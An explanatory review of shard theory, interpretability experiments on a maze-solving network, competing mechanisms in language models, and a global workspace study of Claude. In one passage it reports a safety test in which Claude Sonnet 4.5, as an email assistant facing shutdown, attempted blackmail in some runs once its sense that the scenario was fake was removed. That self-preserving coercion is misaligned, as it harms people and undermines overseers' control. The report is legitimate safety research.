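Shard theory is a proposed explanation of how reinforcement could give a system several drives at once and how those drives share control. The maze network's tendencies to seek the cheese and to head for the corner are an example of such drives. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set out the theory in 2022 as an account of how people acquire values, and its proponents also apply it to artificial systems trained with rewards. LawrenceC, an outside researcher who summarised the theory later that year, describes shards as "contextually activated computations that influence decisions and are downstream of historical reinforcement events".

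### How a shard forms

Turner and Pope's main example is a baby drinking juice. The baby happens to take a sip, and the sugar triggers an inborn reward. The reward strengthens whichever computations led to the sip, so the baby becomes more likely to reach for a juice pouch in front of it. At first this is only a reflex. Once the baby has some model of the room, a reward can also strengthen the decision to turn around for juice behind it. The computations that grew out of these rewards together make up a juice shard, which later leads the baby to favour whole plans that it expects to end in juice.

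The theory predicts that a shard is most active in situations like the ones in which rewards strengthened it, and that the juice shard will aim at juice rather than reward. The computations that earned the rewards were about juice pouches, so the baby comes to seek juice. Stimulating the brain's reward circuit with a wire would mean drinking less juice, so the juice shard would oppose that plan.

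Several shards may be active together and favour different plans, but the baby can carry out only one. Turner and Pope find it useful to view the choice among plans as a kind of bidding. According to LawrenceC, shards influence a planner rather than voting directly on actions. They do this in whatever ways made their favoured plans more likely in the past, for instance by bringing a memory of juice to mind. This is a looser sense of "bid" than a contribution to a logit, since the memory affects an action only through the planner.

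Turner does not regard shards as homunculi. He guesses that even the most sophisticated ones share a model of the world rather than each having its own. He and Pope estimate that most shards optimise only in the sense that a thermostat or a bacterium does. One reader objected that a memory of how juice tasted is a miniature model of the world, so shards that rely on different memories would have partly separate models. Even then, a typical shard would be a context-dependent drive, not a subagent.

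Some shards may pursue a goal strategically in every context, and shard theorists expect these to take over gradually. For example, a shard for staying healthy might steer someone away from a sweet shop, so the shard for sweets would not activate and would get no further reinforcement. LawrenceC also expects agents to become more coherent, but is unsure whether this happens because some shards come to dominate or because shards merge.

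Shard theory gives little detail about arbitration between shards. LawrenceC found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a given agent. The theory also did not specify how the planner works, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine into an action. Selfridge, Brooks and Maes each had to choose a rule for settling conflicts before their systems could run, whereas shard theorists have to discover the rules inside trained networks.

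### When the mouse goes for the cheese

In 2023 Mini and colleagues, supervised by Turner, looked for such drives in one of fifteen maze networks from Langosco and colleagues. This network was trained on 100,000 mazes with cheese in the top-right five-by-five block, so its mistakes are unlikely to come from too little training. It has no memory, so each move depends only on the current picture.

The team first tried to predict the network's choices. They ran it once in each of 10,000 mazes and kept only the runs where the cheese was outside the training region and the mouse had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the corner. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right in 71.4 per cent of the remaining 5,239 runs. A logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from several measurements, did better using three distances.

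| Distances used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All except the straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| All except the number of steps from fork to cheese | 81.9% |
| All except the straight line from fork to cheese | 81.7% |

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased. The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most. Shard theorists would expect this, because every reward in training came from cheese near the corner. The effect of the distance from the fork is more surprising, because a mouse that simply maximised reward would have reason to consider the number of steps to the cheese, but not the straight-line distance through the walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness to the cheese activates cheese-seeking.

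The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. This distance is also closely correlated with the number of steps, which makes the two effects hard to separate. When Mini and colleagues fitted the same regression to twelve of the other networks, this distance had no weight in three and the opposite sign in a fourth. The other two distances had the expected sign every time. The team were more cautious about this distance than about the number of steps.

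The mouse did not always go to the cheese or the corner. In their first write-up of the project, Mini and colleagues say they had expected the network to have at least a cheese goal and a corner goal, and had dismissed other destinations as exceptions. They later decided that this was a mistake and that the network's goals were richer than a combination of those two. By the team's own account, then, describing the network as a cheese shard competing with a corner shard is a simplification.

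### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, which makes 32,768 activations. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. Silencing it made the mouse slightly but reliably less inclined to seek cheese, and he saw no other effect. By looking through the rest, the team found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's position when the cheese was moved.

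To test what these channels carry, Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze but replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the replacement should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and otherwise should make the network behave as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11 per cent when they matched. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

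A second measure gave weaker results. This time the team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

A replacement that should have had no effect changed behaviour more than replacing unrelated channels did. Mini and colleagues suspect they had picked unusually influential channels. They also point out that an average can't show whether many squares changed slightly or a few important ones changed a lot.

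### Moving the target

The team then wrote a false location into the network by setting a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5. This often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze, even if that meant ignoring the real cheese. The edit specifies only a place, and the way there usually winds around walls, so later layers must work out a route, or at least a first step. A reflex that made a left move more likely whenever cheese lay to the left could not do this.

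This is the most goal-like behaviour in the study, but it was unreliable. To measure it, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated the typical probability of a correct move on the shortest path to each target:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps on the path, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$. On 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than either edit.

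These figures are not success rates. If the probability of a correct move were 0.647 at each of ten steps, the mouse would follow the whole path without a detour only about 1.3 per cent of the time. When a reader asked about the largest mazes, the team roughly estimated, without running the statistics, that such edits would succeed about half the time for the top left and 14 per cent of the time for the bottom right.

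On average, the edits raised the probability of reaching targets at every distance from the route to the top-right corner, but they worked less well the further away a target lay. The pull towards the corner evidently still affected the network while the edited channels pulled it elsewhere. Two influences that added together would produce this pattern, but a switch that gave control to one or the other, depending on the target's position, could produce the same averages.

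### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Another kind of edit changes a whole layer at once. To make a *cheese vector*, the team recorded the activations $A$ at the start of a maze, once with the cheese and once without it, and took the difference. Subtracting the vector while the mouse is still at the start has the same effect as removing the cheese, because

$$A_{\text{cheese}} - (A_{\text{cheese}} - A_{\text{none}}) = A_{\text{none}}$$

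The result is more informative once the mouse has moved, because the activations are different and this cancellation is no longer guaranteed. In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese at the fork, but adding it had no effect. The vector also worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent.

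Turner built a similar vector for the top-right corner. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was drawn more strongly to the top right when the maze let it get closer to the corner of the grid. Turner therefore opened a path to that corner, recorded the activations, and subtracted those for the original maze. Adding the resulting *top-right vector* drew the mouse to the corner in a range of mazes, including some where it had previously stopped short. In one maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect, adding the full vector had a strong effect, and adding twenty times the vector wrecked the mouse's behaviour. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner.

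When Turner subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, he got both effects, which he describes as roughly additive. In their paper, Mini and colleagues give an example of the combination but claim only that the vectors sometimes do not interfere destructively.

Separate mechanisms would produce additive effects, but so would a single formula that adds up several factors, such as one for house prices. The failure of the reversed edits is more informative. If each vector set the strength of a drive, adding the cheese vector should make the mouse seek the cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector should make it seek the corner less. Neither happened, and Turner wrote that he did not know why.

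Grietzer suggested that the cheese vector may carry the information that there is cheese in a certain place. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese, and adding it would do nothing because the network has already detected the cheese. In some mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect on behaviour as removing the cheese from the picture, though in a few it did not.

### A drive or a belief

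Grietzer's explanation fits an objection to calling the cheese channels a drive. In the discussion of the first write-up, a team member wrote that they had "looked for 'shards', and (I think) found them". A reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese when it might just encode the network's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the network's belief rather than its motivation.

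The team replied that a motivation has to consist of simpler operations that don't look like motivations on their own. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant the whole chain of computation that attracts the mouse to a place and normally tracks the cheese. Changing where the network locates the cheese would then change part of the motivation. The team also replied that different channels seemed to start slightly different computations, each encouraging the mouse to seek cheese under its own conditions. For example, editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 worked only in certain parts of the maze.

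The first reply is reasonable as a definition, but accepting it means accepting much of the objection. On that definition, the eleven channels are an input to a drive, and the team had not traced the rest of the drive. They wrote that they did not yet deeply understand how later layers used any of these channels. A network trained to avoid cheese would need the same information about the cheese's location. The second reply would be better evidence for separate drives, but it rests largely on looking at how edits to a few channels changed the mouse's route.

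The reader also doubted that editing beliefs would be a good way to control more capable agents, because complicated plans might not change predictably. The team agreed that this kind of retargeting was probably impractical for such agents. They were more interested in how training builds motivations.

Mini and colleagues call the network's goal representations "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". Editing more channels worked better than editing channel 55 more strongly, which suggests that no single channel holds the whole representation. Such representations are compatible with shard theory, because its proponents allow a shard to be a loose collection of smaller computations, but one would not expect them in a module that a developer could delete.

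### Channels that push for a move

Later in 2023, another researcher studied the same network closer to its output and found channels that make the mouse more likely to move in particular directions. A high total activation in channel 121 of the last convolutional layer, for example, makes it more likely to go up. In mazes with the cheese in the training region, the path to the cheese almost always led up when this total was high at the fork. When the total was high but the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95 per cent of the time, but usually didn't find the cheese.

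Channel 121 is closer to a bid than the cheese channels are, because it makes a particular move more likely. But it can make "up" more likely whether the cheese or the corner is in that direction. Channel 73 does much the same for "right". So if the network has a cheese drive and a corner drive, they share at least some of the channels that influence the final choice.

The researcher also silenced channel 121 in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, and the mouse found the cheese in 52 per cent of them instead of 40 per cent. The way to the cheese in those mazes seldom leads up, so silencing a channel that favours "up" would help whatever normally activates it. The result therefore doesn't show that channel 121 is a corner drive. In a separate test, silencing sixteen of the most relevant channels changed many of the network's preferred moves, but the mouse would still have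 gone to the cheese.

The researcher hypothesized that many components each push for a move and the last layers somehow combine the pushes, so that the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner, whichever receives the greater total. This would be close to a designed system that sums votes, except that the components favour directions rather than goals. The experiments showed that one component affects behaviour, but did not establish how the pushes are combined.

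### What a single policy would not predict

Critics of shard theory, including the researcher Beren Millidge, ask why behaviour should split into discrete shards. A network could instead learn one smooth function from situations to moves, in which the influence of the cheese and the corner varies gradually from maze to maze. Another reader argued that the value networks in Go-playing programs, which estimate how good a position is, presumably respond to context too, so it is unclear what calling parts of them shards would add.

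Shard theorists can answer that they never required sharp boundaries, and that a "family shard" is a convenient name for computations that grew out of similar rewards and need not all favour the same outcome. But in answering this way they give up the claim that shards are discrete, which is what the critics were questioning. They are left with a theory of where influences on behaviour come from that makes no claim about how separate those influences are.

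Some shard theorists also argue that reinforcement strengthens everything that was active shortly before a reward, so many features that tend to accompany the reward gain some influence. That would explain why the mouse responds to the corner as well as to the cheese, but not why the two responses should have separate machinery. The work on learning races even suggests that pathways serving several tasks often learn fastest.

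In the same discussion, the team listed several claims that they associate with shard theory: agents have multiple goals that different contexts activate, their history of reinforcement helps to predict which goals will be active, and each goal consists of smaller pieces that researchers can manipulate separately. A single context-sensitive policy would satisfy the claims about context and history just as well. It too might seek cheese more readily near the corner, because mazes with cheese there resemble the ones it trained on. The claim about separate pieces is the distinctive one, but the evidence for it, which comes from editing individual channels, is incomplete.

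The team also argued that the results count against a common view that reinforcement learning selects for goals that maximise reward, with the network's other tendencies only deciding between goals that earn equal reward. Going to the corner region earns no reward by itself, because the mouse still has to find the cheese, so a network with a purely reward-maximising goal would have learned to go to the cheese. A reader replied that hardly anyone holds such a strict view, since it would imply that networks simply memorise their training data. The result is evidence that the network did not learn one simple goal of getting cheese, but not that it learned several shards rather than one complicated policy.

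Team members recorded predictions during the project so that they could not later claim to have expected the results. Their predictions had mixed success. Before the project started, Turner proposed testing whether straight-line distance to the cheese would matter after accounting for path distance. It did in the main network, but less consistently in the others. The team also expected the mouse to seek cheese more often when the fork was near the corner, because it had earned rewards in similar situations. The first regression gave the opposite sign, but further analysis suggested that this was a statistical artefact, so it is not good evidence against the theory.

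Some predictions about editing were more accurate. Turner gave an 80 per cent probability that subtracting a cheese vector would visibly work in at least seven of the fourteen other networks. He judged that it worked in all thirteen that ever went out of their way for cheese, though one case was ambiguous. The fourteenth had been trained with the cheese always in the top-right square and ignored cheese placed anywhere else. Turner made no prediction about retargeting the mouse through channel 55 before he tried it.

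The cheese vector's success supports the claim that networks represent information in a way that lets a simple edit hide it from later layers or reveal it to them. Such an edit would work equally well on a single policy with no competing parts, as long as that policy took the cheese's location into account.

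## Competition between mechanisms inside language models

A single false sentence in a prompt can bring two mechanisms in a language model into conflict, as moving the cheese did with the maze network's two habits. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Francesco Ortu and colleagues used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall from its training that Apple developed the iPhone, or it can copy "Google" from the previous sentence. Attention heads called *induction heads* do much of the copying. They find an earlier place in the text that resembles the current one and raise the logit of the token that followed it.

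The team built 10,000 such prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, and Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024. GPT-2 gave the true answer to only 4 per cent of its prompts and Pythia to 30 per cent. To see which heads favoured which answer, the team compared what each head $c$ adds directly to the two logits:

$$\Delta_c = f_c \cdot u_{\text{Google}} - f_c \cdot u_{\text{Apple}}$$

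As before, $f_c$ is the head's output and $u$ is a word's column in the last matrix. If $\Delta_c$ is positive, the head favours the copied answer.

In GPT-2, the first five layers hardly affected the difference between the logits of "Google" and "Apple". Several later heads strongly favoured "Google". Two others, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, strongly favoured "Apple" and accounted for almost 70 per cent of the heads' total contribution in that direction. Both attended mainly to the word "Google" and lowered its logit, by 1.13 and 1.05. They added less to the logit of "Apple" than the average head in their layers did, which suggests that they suppressed "Google" rather than recalled the fact.

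The two heads still strongly affect the outcome. When Ortu and colleagues ablated both, the share of true answers fell from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. To strengthen the heads instead, they multiplied each head's attention weight on the false answer, "Google", by five, so that the head wrote five times as much of the information it took from that word. Changing only these two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention weights made it give the true answer about half the time. Changing three weights had the same effect on Pythia.

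### Heads that oppose copying

*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reran these experiments with the same models and prompts. The table shows how many of GPT-2's 10,000 answers were true when the researchers multiplied the two attention weights by different amounts. Multiplying by 1 leaves the model unchanged.

| Multiplier | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
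| Both sentences worded alike | 65 | 412 | 1,377 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |
| First sentence worded differently | 506 | 2,186 | 4,895 | 7,651 | 5,427 | 9 |

In the second row, the false statement was worded like "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." The unmodified model copied it less often, presumably because the wording no longer matched. At very high multipliers, the model became unstable and mostly produced other words. Strengthening randomly chosen heads in the same layers had no comparable effect, so these two heads have a special role.

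A head that favours true answers over false ones could produce these figures, since strengthening it would, up to a point, make the true answer more frequent. So could a head that suppresses copying of any kind, because the copied answer in these prompts is always false. Campregher and colleagues tested the two explanations by making the first sentence true, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". A head that suppresses false answers would have nothing to suppress here, but the more they strengthened the heads, the less often the models gave the true answer. With a multiplier of 10, both models gave it less than 70 per cent of the time, and Pythia's other answers were mostly "the" or "also".

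GPT-2 could also often copy the true answer from the prompt, because in 62 per cent of its prompts the subject contains the answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" does. With a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71 per cent of these prompts but to only 23 per cent of the others. It gave neither the true answer nor the false one to 45 per cent of the others. Suppressing "Google" lets the model output the next most likely word, which may come from memory, from copying another part of the prompt, or from neither.

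McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already found this behaviour in both GPT-2 heads. When the model is about to predict a word that occurs earlier in the text, the heads lower that word's logit. The later head also backs up the earlier one. If the earlier head has already suppressed the word, the later head has little to respond to. If researchers ablate the earlier head, the prediction survives and the later head suppresses it more. This backup doesn't require the heads to share an aim, because the later head only reacts to a prediction that is still strong when it reaches that head.

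Oskin compared pairs of contexts and found no components that specifically suppressed a losing word. The copy-suppressing heads do target particular words, but in these prompts they usually target the word that wins.

The heads' effects depend on the kind of answer. In GPT-2, Campregher and colleagues found that each of the main heads consistently favoured either the true or the false answer across categories, although the strength of its effect varied. In Pythia, one head in layer 24 favoured the false answer when the answer was a place and the true one when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so a search for heads with a large average effect would have missed it.

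A second group, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), found further weaknesses in the original study. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, they checked whether the models gave the true answer when the false sentence was absent, as the original team had intended. GPT-2 did so for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, so for many of the rest it may have had no remembered fact to compete with the false one. The main results held after they filtered the prompts properly. But strengthening GPT-2's two heads made true answers outnumber false ones only for prompts about vehicles, computers and telecommunications. More than half of all the prompts were about vehicles or computers, and product names in those areas usually begin with the maker's name.

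Changing the prompt could affect the model's answers as much as changing the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 gave the true answer 50 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the original format. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, they found only one head that strongly favoured the false answer. Disabling it raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 per cent, and strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer was no more effective. They could not tell whether the work is spread over many heads in this model or whether their method fails to detect the important ones.

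There is good evidence of conflicting mechanisms in GPT-2, with some heads promoting a copied word and others suppressing it. Neither group needs to represent whether the sentence is true. From the first experiments alone, a researcher could have correctly measured the suppressing heads' influence and shown that amplifying them made the model more truthful, but wrongly concluded that they formed a subagent favouring the truth. Campregher and colleagues exposed this mistake by testing prompts in which opposing copies and favouring the truth lead to different answers.

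### A refusal that recognition inhibits

One mechanism can also prevail by default unless another inhibits it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examines what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model made by Anthropic, answers a factual question. The paper analyses *features*, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to something identifiable. Features that favour saying "I can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features that respond to familiar names inhibit them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognises the name, which inhibits the refusal features, and it answers "basketball". For the invented name Michael Batkin, the refusal features stay active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model made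 up a sport for Batkin.

The inhibiting wires in Brooks's robot similarly block a module's output without replacing it. Recognising a name removes the refusal but doesn't supply the answer, which has to come from another mechanism. Errors arise when a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question, because the refusal is still suppressed and the model guesses. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the model's false answers, such as crediting a well-known AI researcher with a paper he did not write.

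Brooks decided where each wire went, and an active wire blocked its signal completely. In a language model, by contrast, inhibition between features varies in degree, and training determined its strength. Neither the refusal mechanism nor the recognition mechanism has to pursue a goal. A mechanism that recognizes familiar names can inhibit a refusal without any information about whether the resulting answer is right.

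### Looking for a shared workspace

The mechanisms in the examples so far conflict over a single answer, whereas *global workspace theory* describes competition for access to the rest of the system. Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988 as a theory of consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, summarise the version they developed for the brain. In their account, specialised processors for functions such as vision, language and movement work in parallel and largely in isolation. Their information competes for entry to a shared workspace with limited capacity, which broadcasts whatever gets in to all the processors. The winning information therefore becomes an input for the other processors, including those whose information lost, whereas in Pandemonium the loudest demon's answer simply became the output.

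According to the theory, information enters the workspace abruptly. About a quarter of a second after a noticeable stimulus, brain activity jumps to a widespread, sustained state, which neuroscientists call *ignition*. A weaker stimulus causes only local activity that soon fades. A stimulus at the threshold sometimes causes ignition and sometimes only local activity, but rarely anything in between.

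In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar structure in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They studied whether information is available for report and reasoning, and took no position on whether the model has experiences.

People can usually report what is in their workspace, so the team searched the residual stream for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. Direct logit attribution would miss those that act through later layers, so the team instead measured how a small change to the stream $x$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ alters the final stream at that position and later ones, after passing through all the layers in between:

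$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The average covers 1,000 prompts and the positions in them. A direction may lead to a word in one context for reasons specific to that context, and averaging leaves the directions that tend to favour the word in general. Multiplying a mid-network activation by $J_\ell$ converts it into the final layer's terms, and the model's last matrix then scores every token, producing a ranked list of words.

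The method is called the *Jacobian lens* because a matrix of slopes like $J_\ell$ is a Jacobian. The *J-space* consists of the activations that a small number of these word directions, typically no more than 25, can add up to. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations at any layer.

Its influence is much larger than that figure suggests. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt asking for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the J-space, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The same kind of swap, from "France" to "China", in four prompts changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to match. Several computations evidently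 used the same representation, as the theory predicts for a workspace.

Much of the model's processing doesn't depend on the J-space. When the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model was reading a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. When they removed the strongest J-space contents, accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell close to zero, but the model classified sentiment as well as before. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell less if the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

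### Settling on one reading

To look for something like ignition, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a word that was partly one country and partly another. The first layer receives each token as a list of numbers called its *embedding*. They replaced one country's embedding with a mixture of two:

$$e_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They placed the mixture in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and varied $\alpha$ from 0 (purely country B) to 1 (purely country A). The experiment used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A.

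In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture, so a 60:40 blend gave an activation roughly 60 per cent of the way from one end to the other. From about layer 38 (Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of the network's depth), it was close to one end or the other and switched sharply at a threshold. Even for the most ambiguous mixtures, the activations for individual prompts tended to fall on one side or the other, especially in the J-space.

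This is winner-take-all selection, and it happens so long before the output that a count of the final bids could miss the conflict altogether.

A single computation without competing parts can sharpen a mixture just as well, so the result doesn't show that two parts competed over the reading. For example, the function $3x^2 - 2x^3$ leaves 0, ½ and 1 unchanged and moves other values between 0 and 1 away from ½. Seven applications turn 0.55 into about 0.98 and 0.45 into about 0.02. A stack of layers could do something similar to any ambiguous input. Gurnee and colleagues note that earlier research on middle layers found similarly sharp boundaries as an input changed gradually. Mixed embeddings are also artificial, because ordinary text can be ambiguous but never contains a token that is 60 per cent one country and 40 per cent another.

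### Room for about six unrelated words

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space has limited room, since a workspace with unlimited room would not need competition. They had the model read lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of the words appeared in the J-space. They counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 at any layer where the J-space acts as a workspace.

When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any comma, however long the list was, and only one or two were present at any single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few words, including words the model had not yet read. The team conclude that the model was representing the category, such as animals, through the many words that belong to it.

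A new category quickly displaced an old one. After eight animal words, a single colour word filled the top of the ranking with colours and pushed out most of the animals. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, the words of each category stayed present throughout their block and disappeared within a few words of the start of the next. The change of category, rather than distance, removed them, because words that the model had read much earlier in the same block were still present.

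Some of this competition comes from the measurement itself, which ranks words against one another. A word can drop out of the top 25 because others have risen, even if its own representation is as strong as before. This can't explain why only about six unrelated words were present, since each layer had room for 25. It is a bigger problem for interpreting the displacement of the animals, which may still have been represented at full strength but ranked below many colours.

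Displacement also matters less in a transformer than it would in a brain, because attention can retrieve information from any earlier position. A later computation can still look up the word for an animal after it has been displaced from the J-space.

The team also tested competition between tasks. The model could keep two concepts in the J-space at once when instructed to, even at the same position in the text, but it had difficulty when one of the tasks was a multi-step arithmetic problem. Whether concepts fit in the J-space together may therefore depend on what the model has to do with them as well as on how many there are.

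### What competes for the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found everything that the theory describes. They have no evidence that the rest of the network consists of encapsulated processors with specific functions. The broadcasting happens in a single pass from the first layer to the last, whereas in the brain it depends on loops that feed information back. They observed some competition for the J-space but are unsure whether it is as sharp as ignition. They can read what is in the J-space but haven't identified what causes a representation to enter it, which the arbitration rule determines in the designed systems.

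The lens is also incomplete. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate. For example, the words "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear without any indication that the spider has eight legs.

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery by Gurnee and colleagues a landmark in consciousness research. In the first draft of their commentary, they objected that the team had not demonstrated sudden, competitive entry into the workspace. They proposed using stimuli of graded strength and asking the model to hold two concepts at once. Gurnee and colleagues added analyses to their report partly in response to such questions, and Dehaene and Naccache accept that the results for ambiguous inputs and double tasks point to a system with limited capacity. They are still unsure whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace,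 because the second task reduced the model's performance only moderately.

They also point out that the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else, rather than having units of its own. Their theory predicts that the brain, by contrast, has neurons specialised for the workspace. The lack of dedicated units makes the J-space hard to classify as a module. Researchers can remove its contents and leave many other abilities intact, as they could with a module, but there is no separate piece of the network to take out.

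Most of this evidence comes from a company's study of its own models. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internals of language models at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weights model. His account appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection that Anthropic commissioned.

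Even if the competition for room is real, the competitors are pieces of information. One of the team's safety tests shows how such information can affect a decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the assistant down. In 180 runs it never attempted blackmail, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space. When the team removed the directions for these and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the altered runs it still declined, citing ethical principles. "Fake" was information that the scene was staged, and other computations used it in choosing what to do. It helped to prevent blackmail, but it would be odd to call it a part of the model that opposed blackmail.

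Dehaene and Naccache describe another of the team's experiments, which more clearly separates a piece of information from a bid. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either the implied country or a different one, depending on the instructions. Removing "France" from the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions, as expected if it were a bid for that word. Removing it from the early workspace layers left the model almost as able to name France as before, but when instructed to name a different country, it said "France" about five times as often.

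In those early layers, the representation of France therefore helped the model avoid saying "France". If the representation were a bid to say the word, it should not make the word less likely when the instructions change. Information can have that effect, because a system must identify an answer before it can avoid it. The reader who asked whether the maze network's cheese channels were a drive or a belief was drawing the same distinction, and the representation of France is closer to a belief. The specialised processors in global workspace theory, whose information competes for entry to the workspace, are better candidates for subagents, but they are the part of the theory for which Gurnee and colleagues found no evidence in Claude.

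## Multi-agent models of mind and the voices in a model's reasoning

Kaj Sotala's essay series *Multiagent Models of Mind*, which he began in 2019, uses global workspace theory to describe people, rather than AI systems, as collections of competing subagents. In its *Sequence introduction*, he writes that we usually picture ourselves as agents who act on our beliefs to achieve our goals. He calls this a "leaky abstraction", a simplification that works until some hidden detail affects the result. For example, a person may decide to start work and then put it off all day. This looks like a mistake in reasoning if the person is a single agent, but Sotala explains it as a disagreement between subagents.

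### What a part of a person is

Much of the series draws on Internal Family Systems (IFS), a form of psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz began to develop in the 1980s. Schwartz was a family therapist, and *Development of the internal family systems model* (Brenner, Schwartz and Becker, 2023) describes how he applied ideas about families to the inner life of a single client. In an interview with Kseib (2021), *These parts will fight to the end to protect you*, he says everyone is born with "parts", or sub-personalities, which are valuable until injury or trauma forces them into harmful roles.

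Sotala takes the idea less literally in *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"* (2022), where he describes parts as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times. Sotala doesn't think parts are small minds, though a therapist can address them as if they were. He discusses a client with a "confuser" part that interrupts unpleasant thoughts. He supposes that the client once happened to become confused while feeling uncomfortable, the discomfort faded, and the brain learned to bring on confusion whenever similar discomfort arose. If the client was six at the time, the stored pattern may include other feelings from that age, so talking to the part can seem like talking to a child.

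Like the baby's juice shard, the confuser is a context-dependent drive that grew out of a chance success. It seems to have a strategy because it reliably keeps unpleasant thoughts away, but it can do this without planning.

Proponents disagree about whether a healthy mind has parts. Schwartz regards them as natural. In *My conception of parts work* (2021), David MacIver, who developed his view in discussion with Sotala, describes "stuck modes", which are bundles of emotional reactions that feel like distinct entities. He thinks an ideal mind would have none. Sotala treats division as a matter of degree, from everyday procrastination to dissociative identity disorder.

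Sotala also doubts the word "subagent". In the discussion below LawrenceC's summary of shard theory, he cautioned that the term may not match natural divisions in the mind, so the number of subagents depends on where someone draws the boundaries. He had distinguished goal-directed subagents from habitual ones, which mostly repeat strategies that earned rewards. LawrenceC replied that "habitual subagent" was an odd term, because an agent is supposed to pursue goals. Sotala said that for this reason he had gradually moved towards "subsystems" and "parts" later in the series.

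### How parts gain control

In Sotala's model, parts influence a person largely by changing the contents of the global workspace. A process that monitors sounds may put a sudden noise into the workspace, displacing whatever the person was thinking about. Other parts can then respond to the noise. Innate and learned rules determine when each part becomes active.

Sotala describes arbitration between subagents in several ways. In one essay, subagents vote on changes to the contents of consciousness. In another, they send competing bids to a mechanism that picks a winner, based partly on past rewards and on which subagents have made accurate predictions. He also proposes that a person adopts a new behaviour only if the mind as a whole considers it likely enough to be better, no heavily weighted subagent vetoes it, and the person has enough slack to consider it.

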